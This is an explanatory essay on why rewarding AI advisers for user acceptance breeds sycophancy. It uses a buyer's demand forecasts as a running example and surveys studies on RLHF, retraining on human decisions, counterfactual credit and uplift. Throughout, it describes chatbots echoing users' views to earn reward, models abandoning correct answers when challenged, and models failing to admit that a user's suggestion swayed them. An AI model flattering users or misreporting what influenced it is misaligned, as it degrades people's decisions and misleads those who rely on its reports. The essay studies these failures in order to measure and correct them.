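Suppose the buyer tells a chatbot which way she is leaning on each product before asking for its forecast. The chatbot's reward is 1 if she accepts the forecast and 0 if she doesn't.

If the chatbot repeats her view and she keeps to it, it earns 1 every time. The independent system that is right 80% of the time earns 0.81 on average, because it agrees with her on 62% of products and she switches on half of the others. A system that was never wrong would agree with her on the 70% of products she gets right and persuade her on half of the remaining 30%, so it would earn only 0.85, which is still less than the chatbot earns by repeating her view.

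Repeating the user's opinion is also easier to learn than forecasting demand. To forecast demand for heaters, a model has to learn something about winters, prices and rival shops, and little of that helps with cake tins. Repeating a stated opinion works for every product and subject. During training, the model produces varied answers, and those that agree with the user tend to score higher on all kinds of questions, so training strengthens agreement far more consistently than any particular piece of knowledge.

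Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They consider prompts that contain a false belief, where an answer can either agree or correct the user. In a simplified version of their result, every agreeing answer earns the same reward and so does every correction. Then

$$\text{odds of agreeing after training} = \text{odds before} \times e^{\beta \Delta}$$

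where $\Delta$ is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting, and $\beta$ measures how strongly training pushes towards higher reward. Suppose a model agrees with false beliefs 40% of the time and the reward gap is 0.5. Training with $\beta = 1$ raises the rate to 52%, and with $\beta = 3$ to 75%. If the gap were −0.5, the same training would lower it.

Real answers vary in quality, so the general condition compares the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over agreeing answers with its average over corrections, where $r$ is an answer's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of training. With gentle training, comparing average rewards is enough. With strong training, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase agreement even if corrections have a higher average reward. The size of the change also depends on how often the model agreed with false beliefs before training. If it never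 did, training has nothing to amplify.

The reward gap between agreeing answers and corrections comes from human preferences. In the usual method, raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Only pairs with one answer of each kind can create the gap. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every such pair, the gap is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41.

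Even when raters prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs, the reward model may not favour agreement. For example, if raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs, but only 5% of the time in the rest, where the flattery is blatant, the average log-odds of preferring it is about −0.11. The reward model then favours correction because raters' strong dislike of blatant flattery in a few pairs outweighs their mild preference for agreement in the others.

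For each question, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions and correction on the majority, which suggests that preference training often rewards flattery, but not everywhere.

They then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour by drawing several answers from a model and keeping the one with the highest reward. Drawing more answers made the chosen one more likely to be sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely on the others. That is close to guaranteed, since the same reward sorted the questions and selected the answers, although the researchers did the sorting with answers from a different model. Stronger evidence is that a model was more sycophantic after preference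 training than before it.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own prompts, because an independent rater may not share the user's misconception. If they are right, a thumbs-up button is a particularly risky source of reward, because the person who presses it nearly always wrote the question.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.5 would cancel the gap and keep the rate of agreement at 40%. But someone has to detect the agreement and know that the belief is false, which is hard for a demand forecast. The penalty also doesn't apply to true beliefs, so a chatbot that repeats the buyer's correct forecast for umbrellas would still earn its full reward while adding nothing.

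### Which part comes from training on preferences?

Sycophancy has sources other than rewards. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, from base models, which have only learned to predict text, to released assistants. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how much the sentence changed the model's probabilities.

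Every base model moved towards the claimed answer, and moved further when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. So the models already tended to follow an opinion in the prompt before anyone trained them to please users. But merely mentioning that B was one of the options had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement, so much of the shift wasn't deference to a person.

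A tendency to back down appeared with later training. After a model had answered correctly, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their answers. Every later version gave up correct answers more often than its base model, at every level of initial certainty. When the user named a wrong alternative instead, the later versions switched to it on 61–100% of the questions they had got right, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question.

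Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers before any preference training, was enough to produce this behaviour, so a reward for agreement isn't necessary for it. In one family of models, the fine-tuned version gave way most, and preference training then reduced the problem. In another, the problem got worse at every stage.

The two papers fit together fairly well. Training can only amplify agreement that a model already produces, and Yao and colleagues found that even base models lean towards whatever answer the user puts forward. A reward based on acceptance therefore has some agreement to amplify from the start. But their main tests used small models (7 to 8 billion parameters), multiple-choice questions and at most two exchanges, and excluded models that reason before answering. Neither paper measures the effect of a reward like Cursor's or ChatGPT's thumbs-up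 signal.

They also find that counting changed answers can be misleading. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim outweighs its initial confidence. Later training made the models much more confident, so when they had not yet committed to an answer, the user's claim changed their answers less often than it changed their base models' answers, even though it shifted both just as much. A developer relying on that count might conclude that training had made the model more independent.

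### When decisions become the next model's examples

A company can reward acceptance without setting up an explicit reward, by training the next version of its system on the final decisions people made with the current one. Each accepted recommendation then becomes an example of a correct answer.

Suppose the buyer's chain trains its next system on her final forecasts. She is right on 70% of products alone, the first system is right on 80%, and she switches to its forecast in half of their disagreements, so 75% of her final forecasts are right. The next system learns to reproduce those forecasts perfectly and is therefore right 75% of the time.

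| Version | System right | Her final forecasts right |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 75% |
| Second | 75% | 72.5% |
| Third | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| Fourth | 71.3% | 70.6% |

Each time the system is retrained on the buyer's decisions, it gets worse, until it is no better than she is. If the company checks each version by how well it matches her decisions, every version gets a perfect score. A system that starts out worse than the buyer improves instead, from 60% to 65% to 67.5%, and approaches the same 70%. These results assume that she learns nothing from the system and can't tell which of its forecasts are right.

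*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) gives the general theory. It plots how well people do with a system's help against how well the system does alone. The next version of the system is better if people improve on the recommendations and worse if they degrade them. The process settles when people using the system perform as well as the system alone. There may be several such points, some much better than others, and a company without the true answers can't tell which one it has reached.

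They estimated part of this curve using data from 1,289 of 1,408 participants. Each participant solved ten puzzles, choosing which of 18 items to pack into a bag to get the greatest value within a weight limit. Some worked alone and others saw recommendations from one of six models, whose solutions averaged between 72% and 92% of the best possible value.

People without recommendations reached 90.9% of the best value. Those with the worst model reached 89.4%, which may not be a real difference, and those with the best model reached 92.6%. People's choices were much better than the worst model's recommendations but barely better than the best model's, so repeated retraining should settle at about 92%, slightly above what people reached alone. The researchers inferred this from the six points and did not retrain a model repeatedly.

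The system could have settled at a higher level of performance. The screen showed the value of both the participant's solution and the recommended one, so participants could always have submitted the better one, but they often didn't. Larger bonuses for participants working alone made no difference.

The puzzles were a favourable case because participants could see which solution was worth more. A doctor can't compare two diagnoses that way. Sühr and colleagues advise companies to have outside experts check the decisions they train on, or at least to train only on those they have good reason to believe are correct. This would keep accepted mistakes out of the training data, but the data would still include correct decisions that people would have made without the system. Those decisions can teach the system the right answers, but they don't help measure what it added.

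### Correcting the signal for what users don't say

Developers know that clicks and copies are imperfect evidence, and researchers have ways to correct for some of the problems. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* describes a method that estimates, for each answer, the probability that the user liked it and the probability that she habitually clicks or copies in such situations.

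Suppose users like 60 of 100 answers and copy half of those they like, so the log contains 30 copies. A naive reward model would treat the other 70 answers as failures, although users liked 30 of them. The correction gives each uncopied answer a 43% chance (30 out of 70) that the user liked it. It can also use a different copying rate for each kind of answer, since people often copy a useful fact and rarely copy a remark in a conversation.

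In the paper's tests, the corrected reward model predicted people's preferences better than the naive one on all three datasets. On one, it explained 79% of the variation in preferences, compared with 55% for the naive model. The researchers simulated which users would have acted, using datasets of explicit ratings rather than real clicks. Their proof that the method removes the bias holds only if its estimates of both probabilities are right.

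Even a perfect correction would recover only what users liked. It would treat a sentence the user had already planned to write the same as one that gave her something new. To tell them apart, the log would have to include a third fact about each answer, what she would have written without it, which better estimates of the other two facts don't provide.

Predicting users' replies can help an assistant when its reward doesn't depend on their satisfaction. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to draft an answer, predict the user's reply and revise until it expected the user to be satisfied. They rewarded it for completing the task, such as solving a maths problem correctly, and penalised it slightly for taking up the user's time. On a set of maths problems, it was right 79.6% of the time, compared with 74.1% for a model trained by reinforcement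 learning alone.

That design works when someone can check the answer. The "users" in this experiment were another language model, which had good grounds for its objections because it had reference information about the task. A real user may be satisfied with a wrong answer because it matches her own, so an assistant that revised its drafts until it expected her approval could turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

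## How can credit be limited to what the advice added?

The vendor's rule credits every accepted forecast that comes true, and it gave the echo 700 points and the informative system 680. The log doesn't record what the buyer would have forecast alone, either for each product or on average, and a better rule requires that information. Companies can get it in several ways, but each leaves some room for cheating.

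### Paying only for changed minds

If the buyer enters her forecast before she sees the system's, the chain can count only the 380 products on which the two differ and leave out the 620 on which they agree. She switches to the system's forecast on 190 of the 380, or 50%. Her acceptance rate for the quarter is 81% because it also counts the products on which they agree. A system that only repeated her forecasts would get no credit for switches, because its forecasts would never differ from hers.

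Paying the vendor each time the user switches removes the reward for copying her, but it rewards disagreement. The table compares four systems, including a contrarian that always forecasts the opposite of what she thinks. She cannot tell which forecasts are right, and she switches in half of all disagreements.

| System | Disagreements | Switches | Right switches minus wrong ones | Final forecasts right |
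|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 380 | 190 | +50 | 750 |
| Right 60% of the time | 460 | 230 | −50 | 650 |
| Echo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| Contrarian | 1,000 | 500 | −200 | 500 |

The contrarian gets the most switches, and the 60% system gets more than the 80% one. The buyer would presumably soon stop listening to the contrarian. But a subtler system could contradict her only on products she feels unsure about, where she switches easily and may blame herself when the forecast turns out wrong.

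Subtracting the switches that led her to a wrong answer fixes this. With the symbols used earlier, the credit per product is

$$a(1-p)q - ap(1-q) = a(q-p)$$

which is the same as the gain in her average final result. An adviser paid this way does best to contradict her only when its own answer is more likely to be right than hers.

The rule still depends on an honest first forecast. Suppose the buyer likes the vendor's salesman. On 100 easy products, where she knows the system will agree with her, she first enters the opposite of what she thinks and then "switches" to the system's forecast. If the system is right on 90 of them, the vendor gains 80 points even though its advice added nothing. The chain can discourage this by scoring her first forecasts too. Her own record would then fall from 700 to 620, losing as many points as the vendor gained.

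### How many cases a trial needs

Hiding the advice on some products avoids asking for a first forecast, but it takes a lot of products. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates without and with advice, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The constants give the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. To detect the buyer's improvement from 70% to 75%, the chain needs about 1,250 products in each group, or two and a half quarters of her work.

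Most of that effort goes on products where the buyer and the system agree and the advice changes nothing. If the system also makes forecasts for the products without advice, and the chain stores them where the buyer can't see them, the analyst can compare only the disagreements. The buyer is right on 36.8% of these without advice and 50% with it. Detecting that larger gap takes about 220 disagreements per group, which requires about 580 products per group. Asking the buyer for a forecast before showing her the advice reduces the requirement to about 590 products in total, because each product serves as its own comparison. The drawback is that people tend to stick to an answer once they have entered it.

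A vendor can't improve its result in such a trial by echoing her, but it can benefit if she gets worse at working alone. If years of relying on the system lower her unaided score to 650 while she still scores 750 with its help, the measured contribution doubles to 100, although the chain is no better off. The trial also fails if the vendor chooses which products go without advice, so the chain should pick them at random.

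Withholding useful advice on 1,250 products means the buyer gets about 62 fewer forecasts right, and withholding it on 580 means about 29 fewer. But without a trial, the chain can't tell this system from the 60% one, which would leave her with 50 fewer correct forecasts every quarter. One compromise is to hide the advice permanently on a random 5% of products, which means two or three fewer correct forecasts a quarter. At that rate, one buyer would need about 14 quarters to produce a clear result, and 14 buyers would need one quarter.

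A hospital would find it harder to withhold alerts, because a missed infection is much worse than a few lost kettle sales. It could limit the trial to patients whose risk scores fall near the alert threshold, where an alert does the least good on average, so withholding it is least harmful. But the result would apply only to borderline patients.

### Subtracting the result without advice

A developer who wants to train on contribution, as well as measure it, needs a reward for each recommendation. Research on teams of learning agents has one. When several agents share a single reward, none of them can easily tell what it contributed. *Difference rewards* give each agent the team's result minus the result the team would have had if that agent had taken some default action:

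$$D_i = R(s, a) - R(s, \langle a^{-i}, c^i \rangle)$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is what all the agents did, $a^{-i}$ is what everyone except agent $i$ did, and $c^i$ is agent $i$'s default action. For an adviser, the natural default is silence. With that default, the buyer's system would get 1 for a product she gets right only because of the advice, −1 for one she gets wrong because of it, and 0 for the rest.

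*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) points out that the developer needs either the complete reward function or a simulator that can replay the same situation, and that the choice of default can cause problems. The chain partly avoids the replay problem because its sales figures show how well either forecast would have done, so it only has to know or estimate the forecast its own staff would have made. A hospital can't make the same comparison because it sees only the result of the treatment it gave. Giving no advice isn't always the right default either. If the chain would otherwise use a free forecasting tool, the vendor's contribution is what its system adds to that tool.

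Subtracting the unaided result does not repair every reward. For example, a buyer may lean towards a rise on a product when the system's evidence points to a fall. On such products the system's own answer is right 63% of the time, and she switches half the time. The table gives the average reward for repeating her view and for contradicting it.

| Reward | Recommend a rise (her view) | Recommend a fall |
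|---|---|---|
| Accepted and right | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Accepted and right, minus her unaided result | 0 | −0.05 |
| Final forecast right | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Final forecast right, minus her unaided result | 0 | +0.13 |

Her unaided result is the same whichever forecast the system gives, so subtracting it lowers both rewards equally and doesn't change which forecast earns more. Under the accepted-and-right rule, the system still earns a higher reward by repeating her view. The improvement comes from scoring the final forecast, which also counts the cases where she rightly overrides the system.

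The same holds inside the training algorithm. In policy-gradient training, the model adjusts the probability $\pi(a)$ of each answer in proportion to its reward. A constant $b$ subtracted from every reward changes the average adjustment by

$$-b \sum_a \nabla \pi(a) = -b\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a) = -b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) states the general version, in which the baseline can vary with the situation but not with the action.

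The subtraction can make training less noisy. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) gives a condition under which subtracting the result a team would get without an agent reduces the noise. In the buyer's case, the average squared reward, which drives much of the noise, falls from 0.75 to 0.19. But subtracting her overall success rate with the system would work just as well, and that single number requires no first forecasts.

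The baseline also matters when a system can choose to say nothing. If the system gets no credit for staying silent and full credit for the final result when it gives advice, it will always give advice, even if it only repeats what the person already thinks. To prevent this, the system has to get credit for what the person achieves alone when it stays silent, or credit for only the difference when it gives advice.

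### Paying for a better probability

Rewards based on switches give nothing for agreement, although agreement from an independent system let the buyer place bolder orders worth £38,000. A rule that pays for changes in probability can count it. The idea comes from Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, who proposed *market scoring rules* as a way to combine many people's forecasts, whether few or many of them take part. Each person can change the current probability, and is paid for how much better or worse the new one does than the old one. In the logarithmic version, the payment is

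$$\ln p_{\text{new}} - \ln p_{\text{old}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability given to the outcome that occurred. For the buyer, the old probability is the one she held before the advice, and the new one is what she holds after it. She starts 70% sure of each forecast.

| What the system does | Her probability afterwards | Payment if she was right | Payment if she was wrong | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
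| Independent system agrees | 90.3% | +0.25 | −1.13 | +0.12 |
| Independent system disagrees | 36.8% | −0.64 | +0.74 | +0.23 |
| Echo agrees, and she knows it is an echo | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Echo agrees, and she thinks it is independent | 90.3% | +0.25 | −1.13 | −0.16 |

Over 1,000 products, the independent system earns about 164 points, 75 of them from products where it agreed with her. The echo earns nothing if she recognises it. Otherwise it makes her overconfident and loses about 161 points.

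Exaggerating lowers the system's average payment. If the system agrees with her and persuades her to be 99% sure when the evidence supports 90.3%, the average drops from +0.12 to −0.02.

She can still give the system unearned credit by understating her confidence. If she says she is 50% sure when she is 70% sure, an echo that "raises" her to 70% earns about 0.08 per product. As with the false switches, paying her for the first forecast by the same rule fixes this, because understating her confidence would lose her the same 0.08.

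The order of the forecasts also matters. If the system gave its forecast first, starting from 50%, it would earn about 0.19 per product instead of 0.16, because it would also get credit for what it and the buyer both know. The buyer's forecast has to come first to measure what the advice added for someone who would have decided anyway.

The rule needs probabilities and a definite outcome, so it suits demand forecasts much better than advice about a friendship. It also needs a limit on extreme answers, because if someone calls an outcome impossible and it happens, an adviser who had raised its probability even slightly would earn an infinite payment.

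### Recommending what a recommendation can change

In online shopping, the equivalent is to rank products by how much a recommendation would raise the chance of a purchase, which researchers call *uplift*. Ordinary recommenders rank by the chance itself. Bodapati (2008), in *Recommendation systems with purchase data*, argued for ranking by uplift. *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) gives the example of a shopper who would buy bottled water 95% of the time if the shop recommended it, and an energy drink 50% of the time. An ordinary recommender would choose the water. But if she would buy the water 94% of the time and the energy drink 20% of the time without any recommendation, recommending the water adds one percentage point and recommending the energy drink adds 30.

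Nobody can observe the uplift for one person directly. *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a method that starts by sorting past cases into four groups by whether the shop recommended the item and whether the shopper responded. Each group leaves some doubt about what the shopper would have done otherwise. A hat the shop recommended and sold might have sold anyway, and a hat it neither recommended nor sold might have sold with a recommendation.

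A solution by Sato, Takemori and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation*, uses the probability $P$ that the shop would recommend the item to that shopper. For each shopper and item, the estimated effect is

$$\hat\tau = \frac{ZY}{P} - \frac{(1-Z)Y}{1-P}$$

where $Z$ is 1 if the shop recommended the item and $Y$ is 1 if the shopper bought it. A single estimate is very rough, but the average over many shoppers is correct.

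For example, a shop has 500 customers who love hats and 500 who don't. It recommends a hat to 90% of the hat lovers, who buy it 60% of the time whether or not they see the recommendation. It also recommends the hat to 10% of the others, who buy it 20% of the time with the recommendation and 10% without. Of the 500 people who see the recommendation, 280 buy the hat (56%), compared with 75 of the 500 who don't see it (15%), so the recommendation seems to add 41 percentage points. The formula corrects for hat lovers being more likely to see the recommendation. Only 50 of the 500 customers who don't love hats saw it, so each of those 50 counts ten times. Weighting everyone this way gives estimates of 400 sales if all 1,000 customers saw the recommendation and 350 if none did, which matches the true effect of 5 points.

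The formula depends on an accurate log of the probabilities. If the vendor recorded 50% for everyone, the formula would return the misleading 41 points. It also fails if the shop always recommends hats to hat lovers, because then there are no hat lovers without the recommendation to compare against. So the shop has to hold back some recommendations at random, which brings back the downside of withholding them.

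Sato and colleagues tested their method on purchases simulated from a retailer's records of 2,500 customers over 93 weeks, and treated products in its weekly mailer as recommended. Because the purchases were simulated, they knew each recommendation's true effect. The table shows how many extra purchases the top ten recommended product categories caused per 100 recommendations, depending on whether past recommendations in the training data followed the retailer's actual pattern or each customer's tastes.

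| How the system ranked categories | Trained on the retailer's pattern | Trained on personalised recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| A standard ranking of likely purchases | 2.9 | 12.0 |
| Likely purchases if recommended, corrected for who saw what | 8.3 | 14.8 |
| Added effect, corrected for who saw what | 8.3 | 14.1 |

Both corrected methods did far better than the standard one on the retailer's pattern, but they hardly differed from each other. Most of the gain there seems to come from correcting for who saw what, rather than from subtracting purchases people would have made anyway. With personalised records, which most real shops have, ranking by added effect did slightly worse than ranking by corrected purchases, and an older method beat both. The researchers tuned all the methods using the true effects, which a shop wouldn't know.

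Sato and colleagues expect their method to raise total purchases, but warn that purchases of recommended items may fall because the system stops recommending things people would buy anyway. A manager who judged the method by clicks on recommendations might therefore switch it off.

### Advisers that stay silent

An adviser can also limit its own credit by speaking only when it expects to help. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, train advisers to do this for experts who first make an independent decision. They count the cost of reconsidering a decision after contradictory advice, which takes an expert's time. The adviser tries to minimise

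$$\text{expected loss} = r\,L_{\text{advice}} + (1-r)\,L_{\text{own}} + c$$

Here $r$ is the estimated chance that the expert accepts contradictory advice, $L_{\text{advice}}$ is the loss if the expert follows it, $L_{\text{own}}$ is the loss if the expert keeps the first decision, and $c$ is the penalty for making the expert reconsider. Advice that agrees with the expert leaves the decision unchanged and incurs no penalty, so it scores the same as no advice.

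Suppose each contradiction is a tenth as bad for the buyer as a wrong forecast. If the system comments on all 380 disagreements, she gains 50 correct forecasts but loses the equivalent of 38 to the interruptions, for a net gain of 12. Now suppose the system can identify its strong contrary forecasts, which are right on 80% of 190 products, while the rest are right on 46% of the other 190. If it comments only on the strong ones, she gains 57 correct forecasts and loses the equivalent of 19, so half as much advice raises her net gain to 38.

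Wolczynski and colleagues tested their method on data about heart disease, loans and staff departures, with simulated experts. In one heart disease test, an ordinary adviser that was right 78% of the time made an expert who was right 83% of the time worse, even with no penalty for contradicting the expert. The selective adviser either added value or largely avoided such losses. In another heart disease test, the simulated doctor was right about 90% of men and 60% of women but was equally confident about both. Most patients were men, but the selective adviser gave 65% of its advice on women.

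When missing a disease counted as three times as bad as a false alarm, the selective adviser corrected 70.6% of the doctor's missed diagnoses in younger patients, compared with 49.2% for the ordinary one. It also led the doctor to make 17.6% more errors overall, mostly false alarms. An adviser that maximises value can therefore look worse on a simple count of errors.

The method needs records of each expert's unaided decisions, confidence and responses to advice, which the researchers propose to collect in a risk-free practice period. Real experts may behave less predictably than simulated ones. The objective also rewards advice that the expert will accept, which creates an incentive to persuade. The prototype's stated confidence comes from how often each rule was right in the training data, so it can't simply raise that confidence to win acceptance. A chatbot trained on the same objective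 could learn to sound sure even when its accuracy doesn't justify it.

Because the loss treats agreement the same as giving no advice, it also ignores the value of confirmation. The buyer might recover some of that value if she knows when the system gives advice. In the example, it gives none on 810 products, and she is right on about 662 of them, or 82%. That is above the 75% she needs for a bolder order, so bolder orders on all 810 would earn her about £21,800. This is less than £38,000 because the system now gives no advice when it disagrees weakly, as well as when it agrees.

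### Keeping the two answers apart

A company can withhold the advice from the person who makes the first decision. *Beyond AI advice* compares ordinary AI advice with a *hybrid confirmation tree*, in which a person and an AI system each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their shared answer is the decision. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen any advice either, breaks the tie.

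If the buyer has a colleague who is also right 70% of the time, and everyone's errors are independent, the share of correct decisions is

$$pq + p(1-q)p + (1-p)qp = 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 0.826$$

The researchers applied the method to ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. It beat ordinary AI advice in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points on average. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, those who saw its advice adopted its answer 34% of the time, whereas the second person independently gave that answer 71% of the time. When the AI disagreed and was wrong, people who saw its advice kept their own right answer 80% of the time, but the second person got it right 47% of the time. The method still did better overall because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong.

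Those four percentages can replace the assumption of independent errors in the buyer's example.

| Method | Right out of 1,000, with independent errors | Right out of 1,000, with the rates from the ten datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer sees the advice | 750 | 754 |
| Second buyer breaks ties | 826 | 796 |
| System alone | 800 | 800 |

The tiebreak still beats advice by about four points, but it no longer beats the system alone. The second column is only an illustration, since it combines the buyer's accuracy with other people's behaviour, but it shows how much the method depends on people being right where the AI is wrong.

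The method takes up a second person's time in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. It also doesn't suit tasks that people are bad at. In a test on fake hotel reviews, where people were right only 51% of the time, AI advice with an explanation did better in some versions.

Some of the improvement from 700 to 826 comes from adding a second buyer rather than from the AI. Three buyers deciding by majority vote would get 784 right, so replacing one of them with the system adds 42. An echo, which always agrees with the first buyer, would leave her 700 unchanged. It would also never need a tiebreak, so a manager who judged the scheme by how few ties it produced would choose the echo.

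### Checking whether the answer depended on the user's view

These methods work only if the system's answer is independent of the buyer's own opinion. When the buyer tells a chatbot which way she is leaning, the chain can test whether that changed the answer by asking again without her opinion. It should remove only the opinion. If she also mentioned that a rival shop has closed, that is evidence a good forecast should use.

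Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, turned this into a test. They gave a model a question with a user's suggested answer, then ran the question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had given the suggested answer at first but gave it in at most one rerun. They counted it as not influential if the model gave that answer in at least three reruns or hadn't followed the suggestion to begin with. They left out cases in between. In the buyer's case, the model agreed independently if it still answers "rise" in three of the four reruns, and echoed the suggestion if that answer disappears.

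Several reruns are necessary because models don't always give the same answer. If a chatbot has a 30% chance of saying "rise" in a single rerun without hearing her view, it has only about an 8% chance of saying it three or more times in four reruns.

Zhou and colleagues also asked models whether they had relied on the suggestion. They scored the answers by *balanced accuracy*, the average of how often a model acknowledged a suggestion that had influenced it and how often it gave no credit to one that hadn't. Eleven leading models scored between 0.50, the score for guessing, and 0.66. Nine of them acknowledged influential suggestions only 1–31% of the time. GPT-5 mini did so 71% of the time, but it also credited the suggestion in 65% of cases where it had made no difference.

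The researchers then trained four smaller open models on the rerun test's results to credit a suggestion only if removing it would change the answer. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. The gains were smaller among answers that agreed with the suggestion, where users most need help telling whether the model followed the suggestion or would have given the same answer anyway. On those answers, balanced accuracy for three of the models rose from 0.49–0.68 to 0.74–0.82.

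A model trained this way still follows the user's suggestions as often as before, but it is more likely to say so. Its statements about their influence are wrong often enough that the researchers recommend also rerunning the question when the stakes are high. Training on users' suggestions alone made the models worse at crediting other sources, such as search tools. The test covered short factual questions, where it is easy to separate the user's opinion from the rest of the prompt. With a tool such as Cursor's Tab, the code itself contains the programmer's intentions, so a developer can't remove them and ask again.

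### Waiting for the result

Developers can also ask people to judge advice after they know how it turned out. *RLHS* (2025) describes a way to do this without waiting for the real result, in which evaluators see a simulation of what happens next before they rate the advice. The developer then trains the model on those ratings. In three simulated consultancy tasks and experiments with people, users had better outcomes than with training on immediate feedback, and their satisfaction stayed high. The researchers acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

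Rating advice in hindsight removes much of the reward for pleasant but bad advice, but not the reward for unnecessary advice. A buyer who already planned to buy an umbrella would still see that the recommendation to buy one was right.

A developer could simulate two futures, one in which the user gets the advice and one in which she decides alone, and reward the system for how much better the first turns out. In the second future, the simulated user has to decide as the real one would. If the simulated user knows less than the real one, the system will get credit for things the real user already knew.
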